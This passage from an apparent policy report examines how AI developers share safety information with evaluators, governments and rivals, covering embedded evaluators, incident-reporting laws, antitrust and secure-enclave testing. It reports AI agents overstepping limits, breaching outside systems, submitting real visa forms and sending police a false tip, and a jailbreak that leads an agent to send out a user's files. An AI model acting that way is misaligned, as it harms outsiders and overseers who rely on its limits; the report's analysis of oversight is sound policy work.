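Even on OpenAI's version, the case exposes a weakness in evaluation by agreement. The company decides what its staff may tell the evaluator, and it can decide after the conversation that someone said too much. The employee then risks a career, while the evaluator has a contract and an organisation behind it. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports the researchers' fear of a chilling effect on colleagues. Outsiders often first learn painful facts about a company from staff who explain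 where to look. If the researchers are right, METR may continue to receive approved documents while learning less about the problems those documents leave out.

A clearer agreement could reduce the danger by naming the subjects any employee may discuss with an evaluator without permission, and by barring punishment for honest mistakes about the limits. A named official could decide, by a set deadline, whether to share material too sensitive for a conversation. Companies would keep control over weights and trade secrets, and staff would know the rules before they spoke.

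### Evaluators inside the companies

The dismissals came just as companies were promising outside evaluators permanent access. In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training process as well as its finished models.

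Anthropic first announced a partnership with Accenture, a consultancy, on embedded evaluation, in which evaluators would follow models through training and talk directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

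METR's team followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. The update refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR staff had moved into Anthropic and that the company could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic provided their equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions.

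Removing the veto changed the terms for some of METR's work, but a smaller review published five days later still followed the old terms because METR had started it before the announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have blocked the whole document. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review without a veto lost most of its best evidence while this one lost none, so the formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public gets to read. The smaller review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, though, which gave the company less to protect.

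Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is misleading because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them, as METR discloses, have strong social ties to AI company employees, which might require an accountant in the same position to refuse the job.

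The point about authority is the strongest of these, and Anthropic's decision to drop the check on computing supports it. The case for the point about independence is more mixed. METR has published findings that were almost certainly unwelcome to Anthropic, takes no money from the company, and reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August. It could therefore withstand the loss of a company's goodwill financially, but it needs that goodwill to do this kind of work. METR has also written that it does not claim to audit companies or provide oversight of them, so it is an odd substitute for a bank regulator.

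Accenture's position is weaker on funding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A consultancy as large as Accenture might easily survive losing one client, but the team doing the evaluation might not survive the loss.

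Evaluators with more access still have to decide what to measure. METR proposes that they investigate whether training hides signs of worse misbehaviour, whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much automation is speeding up progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that the science had not kept up with talk of verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and that training may teach models only to pass the tests companies use. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its policy, but not that the policy is good. Cotra therefore wanted companies to publish the underlying evidence so that many researchers could debate it.

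In its report on Anthropic six weeks later, METR asked readers to trust its judgement on much of that evidence. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the access but would have preferred fewer redactions, backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full material. A committee could then read what METR had read without revealing it to competitors. The committee would still need people who could interpret the material, which METR's team had found difficult after eleven weeks.

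## Reports of AI incidents to governments

A reporting law requires a company to tell a government office whenever something goes badly wrong, even if the office hasn't asked, whereas a subpoena would make the company hand over evidence once. California and the European Union already have such laws, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. In October 2026 the White House declared reporting compulsory nationwide, although no federal law clearly requires it.

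Companies were often slow to disclose incidents in 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then sent the news to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Meta became the third major developer to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. AISI reported its own testing incident the same month.

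### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
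- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

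The first three require actual harm. The theft of a leading model's weights would not have to be reported until it led to an injury. The fourth can cover a warning sign, but only a very serious one. Fischer and Presta judged in late November that no incident of a model breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the definition. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

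New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March. That version brought the act closer to California's law but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
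| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
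| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Every frontier developer has to report, but only large ones, with revenue above $500 million a year, face a penalty for not reporting. Each state's attorney general enforces the penalties, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes for California. New York's act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, according to IRMI, a publisher for the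 insurance industry.

New York's deadline is also stricter because of when it starts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. Roughly this kind of delay occurred in the Australian case, where OpenAI later apologised for completing its internal investigation before sharing preliminary findings. Both states let developers amend an early report as they learn more.

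Illinois's SB 315 also allows 72 hours and has essentially the same definition, Fischer and Presta report. Its main addition is a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first in any state law. An auditor who could read a company's logs might find incidents that the company had missed or concealed, which an office that relies on companies' reports cannot do.

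The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American ones, because a single death or serious harm to property is enough. Under the Code of Practice, companies that signed its safety chapter have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. Meta refused to sign, so it has to meet only the AI Act's vaguer requirement to report without undue delay.

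Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a hack that injures nobody. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI did tell the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This shows a practical advantage of the European system, since officials who receive a poor report can demand a better one.

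### The federal demand for reports

The Trump administration has tried to get reports without a law. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external review, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty.

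Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, a role that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could fill.

On 9 October the force announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models, calling this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relaying an Axios report). The statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required such reports, though the government can put pressure on companies in other ways, as it did with the June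 export controls on Anthropic's models.

The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took charge of building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

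The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most detailed federal document, a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the document's central idea, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and so undermines the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place. An event counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect, but not if an attacker caused the behaviour, for example through a prompt injection.

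The three agencies also provide channels for reporting near misses, and they want companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause of a failure before restarting a system. This approach is much closer to what safety researchers need than California's definition is, but companies don't have to follow it.

In November the force apparently changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a closed meeting at which officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, because the existing standards might discourage companies from sharing information. Michael was still working with companies on standard reporting procedures. Emergent is a software company and its account relies on one unnamed official, so the details should be read with some caution. Companies would also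 remain exposed to private lawsuits and action by state attorneys general, since the advice was only for federal agencies.

Companies may worry about who will see their reports. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that officials at CAISSI, NIST's testing centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a developer tells NIST about a near miss, the news may reach political officials who can also restrict its products.

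State law could eventually give federal rules more force. California may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least equivalent. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate California law. New York has a similar provision but would still require a copy of each report. Neither state could apply its provision to a demand as vague as the one made on 9 October.

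### Anthropic's visa applications

The force made that demand after a disclosure by Anthropic. The company had asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. According to Aydogan and Hoefer, events ran as follows:

- **May 2026:** the model submitted one incomplete application for a non-immigrant visa.
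- **August:** it submitted 19 more.
- **8 October:** Anthropic told the State Department, which said it had processed none of the applications and that no agency systems had been compromised.
- **9 October:** Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions, without naming the systems affected, and the Super Intelligence Force issued its demand.

The government therefore heard about the first application more than four months after the model submitted it, and about the others after five to ten weeks. Probably no binding law required Anthropic to report them.

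| Rule | In force on 8 October? | Would it have covered the applications? | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Almost certainly not | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Almost certainly not | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Almost certainly not | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably not | Without undue delay |
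| Super Intelligence Force's demand | No, issued the next day | Apparently yes | Immediately |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No, published on 16 October | Probably, as a control incident | None with legal force |

The applications don't meet any of the state definitions. Nobody tampered with the model's weights, and nobody died or was injured. The category for deception comes closest, since the model went outside its limits. But the model seems to have been looking for a form that worked, not trying to fool Anthropic, and 20 incomplete applications are little evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition doesn't fit well either, because the applications caused no serious harm and the State Department reported no breach.

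If the state laws had covered the case, the choice of deadline would have mattered. Anthropic's October disclosures also included a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company detected in late September. If it discovered the visa applications at the same time, telling the government on 8 October could have met California's 15-day deadline but would have missed the 72-hour deadline by at least five days.

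Neither deadline would have shortened the longer delay in Philadelphia, between July, when the model sent the tip, and late September, when Anthropic noticed. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Deadlines in reporting laws run from when a company knows about an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply and still report long after the incident happened. GovAI's proposals to specify which data developers must preserve, and to make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its developer, would do more about this problem than a shorter deadline.

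SB 53 was meant to catch catastrophes without burdening smaller companies, and the high threshold spares officials hundreds of trivial reports, among which they may overlook a serious one. But it also excludes harmless incidents that could be informative, such as the batch of visa forms. When Anthropic investigated earlier incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, it found that the model tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that moves from a practice form to a live government website may have the same problem. An official who had seen reports of both could ask whether Anthropic's fixes were working, even though neither incident came near killing 50 people.

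### What outside researchers can learn

Reports to a government do not automatically reach anyone else. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's office must do the same from 1 January 2028, and may add other information relevant to safety and recommend changes to the act. Both offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The EU has no comparable duty to publish a yearly summary, and GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with one another.

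No official summary of incidents under SB 53 was due yet in early December 2026. The law's public output so far is mainly the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish themselves. These describe how a company plans to manage risks, so they are a poor substitute for records of what went wrong. The first summary could be nearly empty if no breakout has met the definition, and readers might wrongly conclude that there were few incidents in 2026. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but these too are exempt from public records requests.

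Researchers have learned far more from voluntary disclosures than from reports required by law. After break-ins by its models, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. No reporting law gives outside groups comparable access, but Anthropic could have refused to grant it.

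Public incident databases don't depend on developers to file reports. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors review them and group the news stories and other public reports about each incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Both cover everyday harms such as discrimination and fraud, which the state laws leave out, and anyone can search them.

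The two public databases are limited because they mostly contain incidents that journalists have already found. Google's Gemini incident could not have appeared in either while only the people involved knew about it. Famous companies and dramatic failures also attract more coverage, so a rise in the number of entries may reflect more press attention rather than more failures. A confidential government register could contain logs and technical causes that no newspaper has, but for now the public databases give researchers many more cases to study.

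Independent reporting is also better suited to incidents that don't involve a frontier developer, and Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for it in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold. The law also requires a reporting channel for the public, so a victim could report such a worm to California, but the state office that receives the reports must review only those from developers and may choose whether to read the others.

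### Confidential reports or public ones

The main argument for keeping incident reports confidential is that companies will be more candid. Hoefer notes that a frank report also helps anyone trying to sue the company. If companies expect their reports to become public, their lawyers will write shorter ones and leave out near misses. A detailed report may also be an information hazard until other developers have fixed the same weakness.

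Part of the legal worry seems exaggerated. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. They conclude that companies are mostly not responsible when agents break out and hack. Civil suits and regulators are a more realistic concern, so GovAI proposes testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

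The case for publication is that people outside government need the information too. Other developers need to know about a failure so they can avoid repeating it, and the people affected have an interest in knowing what happened to them. Publication also lets independent researchers question a company's explanation. GovAI acknowledges that the investigations of the Hugging Face break-in, though limited and voluntary, produced concrete lessons for building safer systems.

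Events in 2026 give some support to publishing incident reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed embarrassing incidents without a promise of immunity, so the prospect of publicity does not always stop companies from disclosing. But this evidence covers only incidents that became public, and several of them were likely to become public anyway because they had outside victims. Near misses inside a company have no outside witnesses, so the argument for confidentiality is much stronger for them.

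Since 1976 NASA has accepted confidential aviation safety reports from pilots and others, removed identifying details and published them in a searchable database. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI because there are so few companies, but details of timing and technique often matter more to researchers than the company's name. Regulators could keep the raw logs and the names of people who report near misses confidential, and publish the causes and fixes once other developers have had time to act. Incidents that affected outsiders, such as the visa applications, need less confidentiality, because the State Department already knew whose model had filled in its forms.

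## Legal, security and technical terms compared

All seven arrangements except incident reporting depend on somebody's consent, usually a developer's. The table compares them on the five questions from the start.

| Arrangement | Provider | Recipient | What they share | Compulsory? | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Five developers | CAISI and staff from other agencies | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | No, though export controls add pressure | Terms not public; CAISI's recent model reports cover only Chinese models |
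| UK AISI | Developers, mostly American | AISI | Unreleased models and technical information | No | AISI, which sometimes names the model |
| FMF exchange | Six member companies | The same six | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | No | The FMF, in brief summaries |
| Attack datasets | Companies, universities and competition organisers | Anyone, approved applicants or sponsors | Attacks and the models' responses | No | The organisers |
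| Public research computing | Governments and company donors | Researchers | Computing, credits and open-weight models | No | The researchers, and NAIRR requires them to |
| Evaluators and academics | Developers | Groups such as METR, and successful applicants | Models, sometimes with internal data and interviews | No, apart from commitments under the EU Code | The evaluator, subject to redaction or sometimes a veto |
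| Incident reports | Developers | State offices and the EU's AI Office | Accounts of serious incidents | Yes | Officials, in anonymised summaries in some states |

An example makes the terms behind these answers easier to compare. Suppose a university researcher in the United States finds a short passage of text that defeats the safeguards of four companies' models. A chatbot given the text will help with a dangerous pathogen, and an AI agent that reads it hidden in an email will send the user's files to a stranger. The researcher wants the four companies to fix the weakness and other developers to check for it, preferably before an attacker finds it.

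### Antitrust limits on what rivals may exchange

Antitrust law protects customers from competitors who agree to stop competing. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Safety is a different kind of benefit, so it does not fit easily into this test, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public safety arguments do not fare well under it.

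The researcher can tell all four companies with little antitrust risk, since a university does not compete with them. The companies have to be more careful with one another. Exchanging only the text and a way to block it is unlikely to raise prices or reduce choice, but if they agree to hold back new models until all four have fixed the weakness, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output.

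Company lawyers seem cautious even about exchanging information. According to Just Security, the FMF's director testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for its view of a plan, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow when companies need to respond to a working jailbreak.

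Official guidance would remove only part of companies' legal risk, because customers can sue whatever the agencies think. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, for allegedly agreeing to slow down AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and their case does not concern sharing jailbreaks.

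The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill that two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in July, would protect companies that share information about six kinds of serious risk. These include help with biological weapons, a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay developing or releasing a model, if they notify the Justice Department first. A company that relied on the protection would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address one of the six risks. The Just Security article comes from people who had proposed similar legislation, so it is not a neutral source on whether the bill is needed.

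Many antitrust specialists dislike the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of experts considered how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate their releases. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help, and one noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

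These objections are strong against agreed delays, the part of the bill a cartel would find most useful, but much weaker against letting companies send each other jailbreaks. Congress could protect jailbreak sharing without protecting agreed delays.

### Trade secrets, classification and user privacy

A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, so a company wants assurance of confidentiality before it gives a government its test results or details of a model's design. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests altogether.

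These exemptions make it harder for the public to check what happened next. Suppose CAISI passed the researcher's text to the four companies and one of them did nothing for six months. A journalist who asked for the correspondence might well get nothing, because the company could describe its replies as confidential.

A researcher who finds a weakness while working under a confidentiality agreement with one company may not be allowed to tell other companies about it. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty, for example, had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

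Classification lets government testers draw on secret knowledge, but they can share the results only with people who have a security clearance and a need to know. That excludes most university researchers, many of the engineers who would have to fix the problem, and most foreign governments. CEPA, a think tank, reports that governments around the world do not want to depend on classified American assessments. If the NSA discovered that the researcher's text also worked on a military system, the researcher would probably never hear about it. But the government generally cannot classify work that someone did independently, so the researcher could still publish the original finding.

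Data protection law mainly affects user conversations. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to share personal data and must share only what the purpose requires. Deleting names often leaves users identifiable, since people tell chatbots about their employers, illnesses and families. The United States has no federal law as broad, but companies there must still follow state laws and their own privacy policies.

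The researcher's text contains nobody's personal data and can be shared freely. Finding out whether criminals already use it is harder, because each company would have to search its customers' chats. A company could run the search with software and report only the number of matches. This protects users, but outsiders have to trust the company's count.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

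Similar fears once made companies hesitate to warn competitors about hackers. Their lawyers thought the warnings might break antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that legitimate sharing of this kind should not be a problem, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015.

The act protects companies and others outside the federal government that share "cyber threat indicators", such as technical signs of an attack, or "defensive measures" against one. If they follow the act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, nobody can successfully sue them for sharing, and exchanges between competitors do not violate antitrust law. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), information companies give the government under the act is also exempt from freedom-of-information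 requests, and regulators may not use it for enforcement.

Liability protection for reports to the government depends on sending them through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a company that sends a warning only to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, may not be protected. The act, as published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, also creates no duty to keep sharing, and a company that receives one warning gains no right to the next.

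Whether the act covers a jailbreak depends on what the jailbreak does. 6 U.S.C. 1501 defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it. The researcher's text easily meets this definition when used to steal files through an email. It does so much less clearly when a user types it into a chatbot to learn about a pathogen, because no data is taken and the danger is to people elsewhere. The definition also excludes actions that only break a consumer's terms of service, as many jailbreaks do. A lawyer could argue that defeating a safeguard damages the system's integrity, or that a business customer's contract is not a consumer agreement.

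Official guidance does not settle the question. According to CISA, the act covers AI information that fits the act's definitions. CISA's checklist for reporting AI attacks includes the adversarial prompt and the model's response, so the agency evidently wants to receive some jailbreaks, but the playbook excludes risks to human life and health. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Just Security takes the narrower view that the act does not cover current AI risks. A cautious company lawyer would probably approve a warning about the email attack but hesitate over one about the pathogen, even though the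 same fix might work for both.

The act was in force on 8 December 2026 but was due to expire three days later. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, letting it lapse between some of them. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and also extend the act. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so a longer renewal may become easier.

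Companies have kept sharing in the meantime. Daniel told Roll Call that he had seen little change, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. That would be a particular problem for AI, where most of the channels are new. The think tank CNAS (2026) says the government's planned AI information-sharing centre would rely on the kind of voluntary cooperation that the act makes possible.

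### How testers hold models and dangerous questions

Legal promises do not prevent theft, so the parties also need rules about where the material is kept. Under the usual rule, weights stay on the developer's servers and testers reach the model through an interface. This makes theft harder and lets the developer end access by closing an account, but the developer may be able to see everything testers ask. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep its test questions secret.

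A reduced-safeguard model needs more protection than an ordinary one. The tester has to contain the model, as AISI learned in July, and also keep intruders out, because anyone who broke into the tester's account could use the model's dangerous abilities without a jailbreak. Executive Order 14409 calls for safeguards against leaks and insiders, but the details are not public.

Test questions also need protection, because a question about a pathogen can reveal which step in making it is hard, and because questions often leak into training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps a reserve of questions for its AILuminate safety benchmark that no model has processed. The people who supplied the questions signed strict non-disclosure agreements,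 and MLCommons did not share the questions widely even within the groups that designed the benchmark.

Vetting tends to be stricter when access is more dangerous. Anyone who works on classified tests needs a clearance, and METR limits its most sensitive information to the staff on a particular project. An academic who applies for free credits usually needs only the company's approval. Strict vetting prevents some leaks, but it also keeps out foreigners and independent researchers, including some of the best at finding attacks.

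Few published terms cover what happens to copies after they are shared. For example, CAISI has not announced how long it keeps transcripts and results. People who share warnings often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely a recipient may pass something on. The researcher could put a restrictive label on the text before sending it to the four companies, but the label works only if everyone respects it. The researcher also cannot check whether each company, contractor and government office has deleted its copy.

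### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copy problem: whoever shares information gives up control over its use. It also describes bundling, where people often cannot share one fact without revealing others. For example, someone who proves their age with a driving licence also reveals everything else on the card. People can get around both problems by appointing a trusted inspector to look at the full information and report only what matters. But the inspector then knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so somebody has to watch the inspector. The paper calls this the recursive oversight problem, and METR's work inside Anthropic is a fair example of it.

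Their alternative, structured transparency, means deciding in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it, and then enforcing those decisions. A secret ballot does this without any computers, since the public learns the total but not how anyone voted. The idea has five parts, which apply to the testing of a model as follows:

- Input privacy lets people use information they cannot see. The evaluator tests the model without seeing its weights, and the company runs the test without seeing the questions.
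- Output privacy stops the recipient of a result from working backwards to the hidden inputs. Word probabilities can fail this requirement, since they may reveal a model's size.
- Input verification lets the evaluator confirm where the model came from, and ideally that it is the one the company sells.
- Output verification lets both sides confirm that the computer ran the test they had agreed on.
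- Flow governance stops either side from changing the rules alone.

Privacy and verification conflict because the easiest way to prove that a model is the right one is to show it to somebody. Much of the technical work tries to prove this without disclosing the model.

### Secure enclaves and the double-blind pilot

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to look into. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had used one to test a Gemini model (Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators were AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, developed the software, called PySyft. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the procedure roughly like this:

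1. One side starts the enclave on a cloud computer. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key based on secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expected. This check is called attestation.
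4. The company sends in the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator sends in the questions and the code for the test. Both use encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide trade secrets in its code, but software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides chose. It then shuts down.

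AVERI and Singapore's institute both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI used questions from AILuminate's reserve, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers to its own test. The technical report contains no safety scores, so the pilot is evidence only about the method.

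It was still a clear advance on a 2024 trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, in which neither side had a real secret to protect. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the participants needed 28 minutes to agree on the test and run it, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that time went to moving the files, running the test and returning the results.

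The cost in computing is less certain than the pilot's report implies. Trask, Messing and colleagues put it below 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which made the processor. Other researchers have measured it with different models and software:

| Study | Processor | Cost of using an enclave |
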